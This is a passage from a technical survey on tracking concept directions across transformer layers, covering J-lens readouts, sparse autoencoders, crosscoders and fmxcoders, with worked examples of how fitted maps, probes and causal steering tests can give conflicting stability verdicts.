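In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these layers lack content the model could put into words or whether the average Jacobian misses it. More data probably would not help much, because the J-lens beat the other two lenses with only 10 prompts and improved modestly with more. An output-defined comparison involving an early layer can therefore give a low cosine for reasons unrelated to the concept.

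A derivative also describes only very small changes. If a later neuron responds only when an activation's component along $v$ passes a threshold that ordinary text rarely reaches, the average derivative is near zero, but adding a long steering vector along $v$ could still switch the neuron on. Differences between class means can be long enough for this to matter, so it is worth checking that adding $v_{10}$ to the activations moves the final state roughly along $J_{10}v_{10}$.

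The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it has none for concepts that take several tokens to name. "Prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and "blackmail" as the fragment "black". To find directions for such concepts, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages that break off just before a chosen word. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for other words and multiplied by the inverse covariance. This covariance-adjusted difference of means is a probe for being about to write the word. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, but like the tuned lens, it sometimes skipped ahead to the answer.

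$J_l v$ is defined for any vector $v$, so a displacement estimated from labelled examples does not need to correspond to a token. But most of a concept's displacement may have little to do with putting the concept into words. Gurnee and colleagues took displacements for concepts from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, and approximated each with 16 J-lens vectors. The approximation captured a median of 6% to 7% of the variance. When they used this approximation to swap one concept for another, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the rest of the displacement, scaled to the same length.

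The part that the J-lens misses can still carry information that the model uses. Gurnee and colleagues built probes for properties such as verb tense and removed the component that J-lens vectors could account for. Past-tense sentences raised the tense probe's score by about six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. They saw a similar gap for register, or how formal a text is. The model continued passages in the right register, but the word for it rarely appeared among the top J-lens tokens unless the prompt asked for it. Pulling back the word "formal" therefore tests whether the direction for *mentioning* formality is stable. The model may use a different direction when it writes formally.

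## Feature dictionaries that span several layers

The methods described so far start from a concept that a researcher has chosen and labelled. Sparse autoencoders find thousands of directions without labels, and researchers have used them to follow features from layer to layer. To do this, researchers must decide what counts as the same feature at two layers, and some of the usual criteria assume that the layers share coordinates.

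### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation $h$ from a dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $f$ has one number for each dictionary entry, or feature, and there are usually many more features than the stream's $d$ coordinates. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero, for instance by keeping only the 32 largest. A feature's column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder vector, is a displacement, because the feature adds it to the reconstruction. The feature's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a probe, because the row's inner product with the activation determines whether the feature is active.

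Researchers follow features across layers in several ways:

| Method | What makes it the same feature at two layers | Assumes shared coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries, matched by direction | The decoder vectors have a high cosine | Yes |
| Separate dictionaries, matched by activity | The features are active on the same tokens | No |
| One dictionary for all layers | The same vector describes both layers | Yes |
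| Crosscoder | One activity value helps rebuild both layers | No |

### Matching separate dictionaries

Training puts the features of each SAE in an arbitrary order, so feature 500 at layer 10 has no special relation to feature 500 at layer 11. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) pairs the features of two layers one to one, using the pairing with the smallest total squared difference between the SAEs' weights. Decoder vectors alone worked about as well as all the weights, but encoder vectors alone worked poorly. That fits the earlier point that a probe's direction can change when only the features around it change.

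A simpler method pairs each feature with the feature at the neighbouring layer that has the most similar decoder vector. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) use it on Gemma 2 2B in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, and state that it requires "hidden states whose structure is aligned". They also found that removing a feature's closest match from the earlier activation switched the feature off much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest.

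Both groups link distant layers by chaining matches between neighbouring layers. This doesn't require a feature to keep the same direction throughout the network, because a chain can follow a direction that turns gradually. After ten steps with a cosine of 0.9 each, the cosine between the first and last directions can be only 0.35. A long chain is therefore evidence of continuity between neighbouring layers, and the cosine between its ends has to be reported separately.

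In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) warn against matching features by cosine similarity. The residual stream's organisation might change with depth, gradually or abruptly, so that similar meanings no longer have similar directions. The method also ignores which features real text activates. They dropped cosine matching after unpromising early results, so their warning is more a reason for caution than a report of measured failure. The skip connection partly addresses the first concern because it keeps the axes the same between layers, but the model can still move a concept to a new direction.

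Balcells and colleagues matched features by activity instead. They ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and computed the correlation between the activity of every pair of features in neighbouring layers. This method doesn't require the layers to share coordinates. *Towards Universality* (2024) applies the same kind of matching between Pythia and Mamba, which have different architectures.

Some features persisted across many layers. For example, one for panic and fear had a close counterpart at each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. But more than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart with a correlation of at least 0.95, and in later layers the share rose to 80%.

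In Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues found the opposite trend, with most features in the last layers carried over from earlier ones. The two results come from different models and also use different criteria. Laptev and colleagues counted a feature as carried over if its closest match by cosine was active on the same token, which is much easier to satisfy than a correlation of 0.95 over millions of tokens. We can't interpret either percentage as the share of features a model keeps without knowing how close a match had to be.

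Balcells and colleagues also checked whether the missing features were still in the residual stream but absent from the next layer's dictionary. They searched for each feature along its old decoder vector in the part of the next layer's activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They found no sign of the features there, and suggest that such features may split or merge. The check would miss a feature that had moved to a new direction, because it only tests the old one.

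### When a failed match is not drift

Cosine matching is a poor way to trace causes. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) examines how layer 8 of Pythia-160M produces its features. The study looked for cases where a feature already in the residual stream and a feature written by the layer's feed-forward network together predict a feature after the layer. In 38,125 cases, removing the written feature changed the resulting feature by at least two standard deviations. In 88.0% of those cases, both contributing features had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with the resulting feature.

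The figure was 53.6% in Gemma-3-4B, where only the highest-ranked candidates were tested. High cosines were still informative. In Pythia, when the written feature had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the result, removing it had a strong effect 70.2% of the time.

These results don't show that layers use different coordinates, because a feature in one layer can help cause a feature in the next without sharing its direction. Balcells and colleagues found a layer-2 feature for Estonia that was almost never active unless two layer-1 features were also active, one for the Baltic region and one for certain place names. The model might compute "Estonia" from both and write it along a new direction. The low cosine would then correctly reflect that these are different features.

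Matches can also fail because of the SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Their features match imperfectly, and the average cosine similarity falls as the dictionary gets larger. In Gemma 2, a language model rated almost none of Balagansky and colleagues' feature pairs as having the same meaning in the early layers, and more after layer 10. They attribute this mainly to the early SAEs differing widely in how many features they activate per token.

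A study of drift therefore needs a baseline from two SAEs trained with different seeds at the same layer, much like the split-half cosine for labelled concepts. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes SAEs that would allow this comparison, with extra random seeds at four depths for each Gemma 3 model. If features match at least as well between depths as between seeds, the mismatch between depths is not evidence of a change in the model.

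### One dictionary for every layer

Training a single dictionary on all layers avoids the need to match features between layers. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this for the 12-layer BERT in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, and justified it by the skip connections. Each feature has the same direction in every layer, and only its strength can vary. If a concept's direction changes between layers, the dictionary needs a second feature for it.

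Yun and colleagues averaged each feature's 1,000 largest activity values at every layer. The averages changed smoothly with depth, and the researchers concluded that a strong early feature is carried to the end with gradually decaying weight. But the 1,000 tokens with the largest values can differ between layers, so the averages could change smoothly even if a feature were active on some tokens at layer 4 and quite different ones at layer 5.

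Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, distinguished between these possibilities. They trained one SAE on the activations of all layers, mainly in Pythia models, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. For a given token, a feature was often active at only one layer, and that layer differed between tokens. They had expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in later ones.

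To measure this, they treated a feature's activity as a distribution over layers and computed its variance. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 for half of its tokens and only at layer 9 for the rest, with equal strength. The variance is 0 for any single token but 9 over all tokens. In the real models, a feature's variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. A feature's variance over all tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance over all features and tokens, so most features were not tied to one depth.

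One explanation is that the concept's direction rotates between layers, so a different feature represents it at the next layer. Lawson and colleagues looked for duplicate features with similar decoder vectors and found few. This makes copies rotated by up to about 60 degrees unlikely, but copies rotated by nearly 90 degrees would look like unrelated features.

A feature can also become inactive at a later layer without its direction changing. Lawson and colleagues rescaled the activations before encoding them, and in their main setup the SAE kept only the 32 strongest features. If a concept's contribution to the residual stream stays the same while the stream vector doubles in length, that contribution is half as large after rescaling, and the concept's feature can drop out of the top 32.

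Good reconstruction also doesn't show that the layers share directions. The combined SAE reconstructed activations about as well as separate SAEs did, but for Pythia-70m it had 32,768 features for six layers, or more than 5,000 per layer. A dictionary that large has room for many features specific to each layer.

### The tuned-lens test

Lawson and colleagues then dropped the assumption of shared coordinates. For Pythia-70m, 160m and 410m, they passed each layer's activation through that layer's pretrained tuned-lens translator before encoding it, and applied the translator's inverse after decoding. If the layers hold the same features in different coordinates, and the translators correct for the difference, each feature should be active at more layers than without them.

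This did not clearly happen. For single prompts, activity spread over somewhat more layers, but over all tokens the share of variance within individual features fell to between 37% and 41%, so features became more tied to particular depths. Lawson and colleagues describe the overall findings as qualitatively similar to those without the lens.

The modest rise for single tokens may also be partly an effect of the metric, which divides a feature's variance for one token by its variance over all tokens. If the variance over all tokens falls from 60% to 40% of a fixed total, the ratio rises by half even when nothing changes for any single token.

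The test counts against the idea that activity looks confined to single layers mainly because the SAE lacks the tuned lens's correction. It is weaker evidence that the layers share directions, because the translators learn to predict the model's output rather than to align features. Training barely changes a translator along directions that hardly affect the next token, so features misaligned along those directions would stay misaligned.

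Elsewhere, the translator may overcorrect. It can move a feature towards the tokens that usually follow it, by different amounts at different layers. If a feature already had the same direction at two layers, these unequal corrections would make the directions differ, which might explain why features became more specific to particular layers.

Fitting a rotation or regression map to the activations themselves would be a more direct test, but it would need a positive control. One could apply a known rotation at each layer, check that multi-layer activity drops, and then check that undoing the rotation restores it. Without this kind of control, a null result could mean either that the coordinates already agree or that the map failed to align them.

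### Crosscoders

A crosscoder gives each feature a separate decoder vector at every layer. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary research note from Anthropic, compute one set of activity values from all layers together and use it to rebuild each layer:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_l W^{l}_{\text{enc}}\,h_l + b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat h_l = W^{l}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^{l}_{\text{dec}}.$$

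The training loss is the sum of the squared reconstruction errors and a penalty on feature activity, with the penalty weighted by the lengths of each feature's decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the dictionary of Yun and colleagues identifies a feature by its direction, whereas a crosscoder identifies it by the inputs that activate it. A crosscoder feature's direction can therefore change from layer to layer, and one can measure how much it changes.

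They trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, it had a lower loss than separate SAEs, which they take as evidence of substantial linearly correlated structure across layers. Most features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it, but many still had long decoder vectors at most layers.

Feature directions were much more stable than chance, but most drifted substantially, even across layers where the decoder vectors remained long. Some features kept a fairly stable direction wherever they were strong, and others turned about as quickly as they faded. A few of the examples lasted through the whole model while turning rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the skip connections are not just passively relaying these features.

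A related experiment suggests how a feature's direction could change between layers. A crosscoder was trained on the residual stream before a feed-forward network and on that network's output. Many features appeared in both places, but each feature's two directions were only weakly correlated. The network seems to pass on many features along a different direction, as in the earlier example of a layer that reads a concept along $v$ and writes it along $u$.

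It helps to work out what a decoder vector measures. Suppose a feature is either on (1) or off (0), and its activity is unrelated to that of other features. Ignoring the penalty, the decoder vector that minimises the error at layer $l$ is

$$d_l = \mathbb{E}[h_l \mid \text{on}] - \mathbb{E}[h_l \mid \text{off}].$$

This is a difference of class means, with the feature's activity as the label. The cosine between $d_{10}$ and $d_{20}$ is therefore a direct comparison, and a low value has the same possible explanations as before. The crosscoder identifies the feature without assuming that the layers share coordinates, but saying that the feature's direction drifts still requires that assumption.

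Decoder lengths could help distinguish added content from replaced content, because the fraction $\rho$ of the original difference that survives at a later layer depends on the vectors' lengths, which a crosscoder records. Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer's activations before training, so one would first have to undo that scaling. The scaling also complicates the observation that features fade. If the stream doubles in length over ten layers, a displacement that persists unchanged will have a decoder vector half as long after normalisation.

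### How many layers drive a crosscoder feature

A crosscoder can combine evidence from all layers to decide whether a feature is active, but nothing in its loss requires it to. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested how many layers each feature actually uses. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models and compared two measures, both of the form

$$c = \frac{\sum_l s_l}{\max_l s_l},$$

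which runs from 1, when a single layer accounts for everything, to 8, when all layers count equally. For *norm coherence*, $s_l$ is the length of the decoder vector at layer $l$. For *functional coherence*, it is the average relative change in the feature's activity when they set the crosscoder's input from layer $l$ to zero.

In a standard crosscoder on Pythia-410M, norm coherence averaged above 7, but functional coherence was about 2. A feature whose activity changes by 90% when one layer is left out, and by 10% when any one of the other seven is left out, has a functional coherence of 1.8. Judging by its decoder vectors, a typical feature spans the whole range of layers, but one or two layers determine when it is active.

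Demou and colleagues blame the training objective, which scores each layer's reconstruction separately and does not penalise reliance on a single layer. Because the residual stream carries much information forward, reading a feature at the layer where it is clearest may be enough to predict how it appears at other layers.

If layer 10 alone determines when a crosscoder's digit feature is active, the feature's decoder vector at layer 15 is roughly the average difference at that layer between digits and other tokens. That difference includes anything the model has computed about digits after layer 10, such as a prediction that a unit of measurement comes next. A low cosine between the decoder vectors at layers 10 and 15 may therefore mean that the feature's direction has changed, or that the layer 15 vector mostly describes other features that accompany digits. Because the feature's activation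 depends only on layer 10, the crosscoder doesn't show whether the feature can be read at layer 15.

Some dictionaries are designed to read each feature from only one layer. The crosscoders in *Gemma Scope 2* use each feature to help reconstruct that layer and later ones, while cross-layer transcoders use it to help predict the outputs of the feed-forward networks at those layers. In two open cross-layer transcoders, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that features not aligned with a single neuron generally had more than 80% of their decoder norm in later layers. A feature can therefore have long decoder vectors at many layers even though it depends on only one.

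Low functional coherence doesn't show that the model keeps a concept at only one or two layers, either, because the concept could be readable at all eight while the crosscoder uses only the most convenient ones. The measurements come from middle layers and single training runs. The 18-layer crosscoder of Lindsey and colleagues used a different sparsity method, and its features may depend on more layers. Until someone measures this, its published directions are hard to interpret.

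The fmxcoder is Demou and colleagues' remedy. During training, it hides each layer's input at random with a probability of 5%, but still has to rebuild every layer, which penalises features that depend on one. It also builds the encoder and decoder vectors for all layers from shared factors. Together, the two changes roughly doubled average functional coherence in Pythia-410M, while the factors alone did not raise it. The following features come from an fmxcoder trained on Gemma 2 2B:

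| Tokens that activate the feature | Functional coherence | Norm coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs of advocacy ("lobbying", "pleaded") | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| US states and cities | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Digits | 1.0 | 5.8 |
| Short word fragments | 1.0 | 6.5 |

A language model judge classified 3,319 of this fmxcoder's features as semantic, compared with 405 of the standard crosscoder's. Features with high functional coherence are better candidates for a single concept that persists across layers, because the encoder uses information from several layers to detect them.

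Their decoder vectors are not free of assumptions about coordinates, though. With the factorisation that Demou and colleagues use, feature $i$ has the decoder vector

$$d_{i,l} = M_l\,g_i$$

at layer $l$, where $g_i$ is a code that belongs to the feature and $M_l$ is a matrix that all features at that layer share. This is close to having an alignment map for each layer, learned together with the dictionary. A feature can turn with depth only in ways that these shared matrices allow, so part of any drift in an fmxcoder's directions may come from the factorisation.

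## How the choice of map changes a stability verdict

An fmxcoder learns its maps along with its features and direct comparison uses no map, but both methods end by computing the cosine between two vectors. Because that cosine depends on the map as well as the model, two researchers with the same activations and labelled examples can reach opposite conclusions about whether a concept's direction is stable across layers.

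### A worked example

Suppose a layer keeps its input and writes three units along the second axis for each unit on the first:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A concept with displacement $(1, 0)$ before the layer has displacement $(1, 3)$ after it. Comparing the two directly gives a cosine of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.316$, an angle of about 72 degrees, so the concept's direction looks clearly unstable.

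Now fit a Procrustes map, with activations that vary equally in all directions before the layer. In two dimensions, the best rotation for this matrix turns by

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{a_{21} - a_{12}}{a_{11} + a_{22}} = \arctan\frac{3}{2} = 56.3^\circ.$$

It maps $(1, 0)$ to $(0.555, 0.832)$, which has a cosine of 0.965 with $(1, 3)$. A regression map recovers $A$ exactly because the layer is linear, so it gives a cosine of 1. If later layers change nothing, an output-defined map also gives 1, since both displacements reach the output as $(1, 3)$.

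The probe $(1, 0)$ transforms by $A^{-\top}$, which leaves it unchanged. Retraining the probe after the layer gives the same result, because the within-class covariance there is $AA^\top$ and $(AA^\top)^{-1}(1, 3)$ is $(1, 0)$. Directly comparing probes trained at the two layers therefore gives a cosine of 1, while directly comparing differences of class means on the same data gives 0.316.

The layer left the old content in place and added new content that depends on it. None of the cosines shows this. Partial erasure could also produce 0.316, and a reader might infer from 0.965 a rotation that the layer did not perform. The regression map would give 1 even if the layer had erased the old content.

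The retained fraction $\rho$ comes closer. It equals 1 here, so the class difference along the old direction is intact. But $\rho$ is not enough either, as a different layer shows:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This layer turns every vector by 72 degrees and lengthens it by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$. Like $A$, it sends $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 3)$, so nothing computed from the two displacements alone can distinguish it from $A$.

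| Comparison | Layer $A$ (keeps and adds) | Layer $B$ (turns everything) |
|---|---|---|
| Displacements, no map | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| Displacements, Procrustes map | 0.965 | 1 |
| Displacements, regression map | 1 | 1 |
| Retained fraction $\rho$ | 1 | 1 |
| Probes, no map | 1 | 0.316 |

The difference matters for a monitor that keeps reading the first coordinate. $A$ leaves this coordinate unchanged, while $B$ replaces it with $x_1 - 3x_2$. After $B$, the class means still differ by 1, but the variance within each class has risen from 1 to 10, so the classes are much harder to tell apart using this coordinate. Determining what a layer did to a concept requires the displacement, including its length, as well as the probe and the spread within each class.

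The Procrustes result also depends on how the fitting text varies. If that text has nine times as much variance along the first axis, the rotation becomes 69.7 degrees and the cosine rises above 0.999. If it has nine times as much along the second axis, the rotation is 16.7 degrees and the cosine falls to 0.58.

Another concept has displacement $(0, 1)$. Layer $A$ leaves it unchanged, so direct comparison gives 1. The original 56.3-degree rotation turns it away from that direction, so comparison through the map gives 0.555. The map therefore makes this unchanged concept look unstable, even though it made the earlier concept, which did change, look stable.

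### False instability

Direct comparison gives a low cosine whenever layers add enough content to a concept or reorient it, even if the concept still serves the same function. The low averages that Henry and Kocielnik and colleagues report could include many such cases.

Two vectors can have similar effects even when their cosine similarity is low. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) built vectors for six emotions from stories and again from images. Within a single model, the two vectors for one emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet adding either one to the activations for a photograph of a face shifted the model's reading of the face towards that emotion by a similar amount. Both vectors came from the same depth, so different coordinates can't explain the low similarity.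 Each vector presumably contains the emotion plus much that is specific to stories or to images.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a separate steering vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems. They then injected one vector at a time and recorded how it changed the activations at later layers. This requires no fitted map, because the model itself carries the vector forward.

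The change soon became nearly orthogonal to the vector trained for the layer it had reached. By the end of the network, however, the average changes from different injection layers had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other, except for the last layer's own vector, which had a cosine of about 0.21 with the others. The vectors therefore appear unrelated when compared in the middle of the network, even though most of them have nearly the same effect at the output.

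Sinii and colleagues conclude that different layers rely on different learned mechanisms. As evidence, they trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be orthogonal to the originals, and neither steered as well, so an arbitrary direction would not have worked as well. Training also rewarded every vector for the same thing, which makes their agreement at the output less surprising. Both verdicts can be right because a model can produce the same output through different mechanisms.

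### False stability

A flexible map can make a concept look stable by construction. Write the later activation as the map's prediction plus an error, $h_m = Ah_l + b + e$. Averaging over each class and subtracting gives

$$v' = Av + (\bar e^{+} - \bar e^{-}).$$

If the map predicts activations well on the concept's examples, its errors are small in both classes and $Av$ is close to $v'$. This is true whatever the layers computed, as long as the result is linearly predictable.

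Fitting the map on the concept's own examples makes agreement certain. With 500 sentences and 4,096 dimensions, an unpenalized regression map will normally fit every example exactly. The mapped cosine is then 1 for *any* division of the sentences into two classes, including a random one.

Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that their transport operators undercount new features, because a linear map cannot distinguish a feature that earlier layers passed on from one that later layers built as a new linear combination. A high mapped cosine therefore shows only that a direction in the later layer can be linearly predicted from the earlier one.

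Direct comparison can also make a representation look stable when it isn't. Henry suggests that a direction can persist through the network while the concept it represents changes. If the formal sentences in a dataset are also longer, a direction could track formality at layer 10 and length at layer 20, and the difference between the formal and informal class means would lie along it at both layers. The cosine similarity between the two differences would be high, and only examples in which formality and length vary independently would reveal the change.

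Some high cosines are artefacts of the calculation. In Henry's comparison across segment boundaries, the last segment has no later layer, so its cosine compares the final layer with itself and is always 1. Including these 493 values with the 598 real ones would raise the average from 0.828 to 0.906.

Comparing directions at the output can also mislead, because different concepts can promote the same words. Yang and colleagues took a task vector trained on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and applied it to six other tasks. It reached 46% accuracy on RTE, which uses the same two label words, and at most 1.3% on the rest. They conclude that a task vector's direction depends strongly on the label words. But RTE is also about whether one sentence follows from another, so the similar content could explain the result as well as the shared labels. A cleaner test would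 pair unrelated tasks that use the same labels.

### Controls for fitted maps

The fit has to exclude the concept being tested and closely related words. When Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation between the J-lens vectors of different models, they held out some concepts for testing and allowed no test word to share a stem with a word in the fit. Otherwise, including "formal" in the fit could improve the test result for "formality".

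Xing and colleagues fitted rotations between vision-language models without using any emotional images. From Ministral-3 to Qwen3-VL, a rotation fitted on 3,000 general photographs raised the average cosine between matching emotion vectors from near zero to 0.47. A rotation fitted on 3,000 neutral faces, which resemble the test images more closely, raised it to 0.70. The cosine after mapping therefore depends partly on how well the fitting data suit the concept, so the fit is worth repeating on a different kind of text. For formality, one could fit on text in a single register, since ordinary text mixes several.

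A mapped cosine should also be compared with a baseline from mismatched concepts. *SHIFT* (2026) reports such a baseline for two versions of the image generator Flux.1. The directions for nudity in the two versions had an average cosine of 0.709, compared with 0.251 for a different concept and 0 for random vectors. A study of two layers could tabulate the cosines between every mapped layer-10 concept and every layer-20 concept. Matching pairs should have clearly higher cosines than mismatched ones.

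A constant prediction can also score surprisingly well. In *Steering Awareness*, predicting the same average change for every injected concept vector gave a cosine of 0.31, compared with 0.85 for the affine map, so that part of the agreement is not specific to any concept.

Shuffling shows how much agreement the fitting procedure produces by itself. One control shuffles the pairs, matching each layer-10 activation with the layer-20 activation of another token, and refits the map. If matching concepts still agree, the agreement doesn't come from the correspondence between layers. Shuffling the concept labels instead tests whether the map would make any two displacements look alike. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) uses shuffled labels and randomly chosen coordinates as controls for alignment between models, and also varies the rank of the map.

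Xing and colleagues ran a leave-one-out test within each model, using permutations as a baseline. They fitted a rotation from the text vectors to the image vectors on five emotions and tested it on the sixth. For three of the four image collections, the held-out cosine was 0.29 to 0.53, and all 27 comparisons were clearly above the permuted baseline. For the fourth, a set of real faces called RAF-DB, the cosine was 0.08 to 0.21, and only four of nine comparisons were clearly above the baseline.

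The RAF-DB result also shows why the identity map should be reported alongside every fitted map. Before alignment, text and image vectors for the same emotion always had an average cosine of at least 0.15. The fitted rotation gave 0.08, which is worse than using no map. Zhou and colleagues report the identity map at all 13 layers of their language models, and the rotation did better at every layer, as expected between separately trained models. The identity map is a much stronger baseline between layers of one model, where the relevant figure is how much a fitted map improves on it.

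Finally, mapping through an intermediate layer should give the same result as mapping directly, and regression maps can fail this check just as rotations can. Suppose the layers between 10 and 15 add unrelated content to the first coordinate, with the same variance as the original content, and the layers between 15 and 20 remove it using a copy held at another token. The direct regression map from layer 10 to 20 is the identity. The two-step map through layer 15 halves the first coordinate, because the regression from layer 15 cannot separate the original content from the added content. The two-step map therefore turns the displacement $(1, 1)$ by 18 degrees.

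The method in *J-CoT* writes a layer's activation as a weighted mix of that layer's J-lens token directions, then rebuilds it at another layer by applying the same weights to the other layer's directions. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove that the two routes agree for this method if, at each intermediate layer, reading the weights back from the rebuilt activation returns the weights used to build it.

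Passing this check is weak evidence by itself. Sweeney points out that a set of maps without closed loops is automatically consistent, and that independent maps that do agree around loops may still not be meaningful. The identity map, for example, composes perfectly whatever the layers do. Chen and colleagues provide an example between models. When they mapped Gemma 2 2B's activations into Gemma 2 9B and ran the rest of the larger model on them, its loss rose by 39%. Mapping the activations there and back raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. The two maps are almost perfectly consistent, partly because they were trained to be, yet the mapped activations work poorly in the larger model.

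### The causal test

None of these controls shows whether the model *uses* the two directions in the same way. To test that, one can intervene at layer 20 with three vectors in turn: the unmapped layer-10 displacement, the same displacement after mapping, and layer 20's own displacement (the native vector). If the unmapped vector changes the output as the native one does, the original direction is still usable. If only the mapped vector matches the native one, the concept needs converting between layers. If neither does, the map may have failed or the model may have re-encoded the concept nonlinearly. If the native vector itself has no effect, layer 20 is a poor place to steer and the test provides no evidence about the directions.

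Scaling vectors to the same length can distort a comparison of their effects. In the example with layer $A$, if later layers use only the first coordinate, the unmapped vector $(1, 0)$ and the native vector $(1, 3)$ have identical effects. If the researcher first scales both to length 1, the native vector's first coordinate drops to 0.316, so the native vector looks less than a third as effective as the unmapped one.

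Sadeghi and Becker scale each vector until it changes the model's predictions on neutral text by a fixed average KL divergence, instead of matching the vectors' lengths, and then compare the vectors' effects on the concept. They also test random directions scaled to the same divergence. In one experiment, they steered models towards saying that they didn't know an answer. On questions where a model kept changing its wrong answer, the intended displacement raised the rate of such responses by 18 to 44 percentage points, while a random one raised it by 1 to 9 points.

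*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts an effect as specific to a direction only if every control produces less than half that effect. The controls are a random direction, an orthogonal one, and one taken from the wrong layer or the wrong source model. Using the wrong-layer control in a study of depth assumes that a concept's direction changes between layers, which is what the study is meant to test. A concept with a stable direction would fail because its vector from another layer would also work.

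It also helps to compare effects on more than the target concept. Murphy and Brostow show that adding a vector along one token's J-lens direction changes every other token's score, to a first approximation, in proportion to the inner product of the two tokens' directions. Two vectors can raise the score of "formal" equally but affect the rest of the vocabulary quite differently.

Xing and colleagues tested all three versions, though between models rather than layers. An unmapped emotion vector from Ministral-3 had essentially no selective effect when added to Qwen3-VL. After mapping, it raised the log-probability of the matching emotion by 3.33 with the rotation fitted on photographs and by 4.11 with the one fitted on neutral faces, compared with 4.96 for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. The rotation fitted on photographs kept about two thirds of the native effect despite a cosine of only 0.47.

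No published experiment appears to have compared unmapped, mapped and natively trained vectors between separate layers of one model. Sinii and colleagues come closest, with a test that spans only half a layer. They took the vector trained for the input of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's last layer and moved it to the point between that layer's attention step and its feed-forward network. Without a map, the vector kept over half of its accuracy gain. Passing it through the value weights of a single attention head, which amounts to adding a copy transformed by a fixed matrix, restored the rest of the gain. A vector trained for this point did as well as the original.

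So the direction partly persists here, and a linear map taken from the model's weights supplies the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unmapped vector kept about 70% of the gain and a native vector again matched the original, but no single head supplied the remaining gain.

They also moved each vector past the whole last layer without a map. In both models, it then performed about as well as the vector trained for that point, but worse than in its original place. This is a success for the unmapped vector, but a vector at the very end of a network can act only by directly changing token scores, while one in the middle has far more computation after it. In Qwen, the last layer's vector works mainly by making the answer start with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the improvement.

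Five other experiments within one model cover part of the test:

- Panickssery and colleagues suggest that the effect of their unmapped layer-13 vector drops around layer 17 because the model has already used the relevant information by then. If so, layer 17's own vector should fail there too, which a plot of both would show. They also kept the vector's length fixed while the stream grew, though gradual growth seems unlikely to cause a steep drop.
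- Yang and colleagues compared vectors derived from their task-vector operator with native ones, but did not test a vector from another layer.
- *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) estimates a concept's direction at one layer, carries it to several others and uses it there to replace one concept with another, in 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts. Its test conditions differ in whether they delete the old concept, add the new one or do both. All of them use carried vectors, so they test the concept and leave the map untested.
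- *FishBack* (2026) compares mapped and unmapped versions of a metric, a rule for measuring how much a change disturbs the output probabilities. The method uses it to choose steering directions with few side effects. Carrying the metric back from the output with the Jacobian led to less unwanted distortion than using it unmapped, in every case across three models and ten layers, although the difference was not significant in Llama-3-8B.
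- Wu and colleagues read an activation's weights on the J-lens token directions at layer 28 of Qwen3-8B and rebuild a vector from them at layer 12 for another round of reasoning. With this method, the model averaged 53.9% on four benchmarks, compared with 51.5% when a trained adapter did the carrying. The benchmarks score answers to whole problems, so they don't show whether any single concept arrived intact.

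The missing experiment would take little extra work for anyone who already has displacements at two layers. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) gives a rule for mapping from a later layer back to an earlier one. The rule uses the pseudo-inverse of the forward map, which is the closest thing to an inverse when a matrix may not have one. In the example, it takes $(1, 3)$ back to $(1, 0)$.

### Choosing a comparison

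"Is the direction stable?" combines several questions, and their answers differ for layer $A$. The last column uses the concepts with displacements $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ from the worked example and assumes that no later layer changes the stream before the output.

| Question | Comparison | Answer for layer $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Will this same vector work at another layer? | Insert it there unmapped, beside the native vector, with equal side effects on neutral text | Only if the output depends on the first axis |
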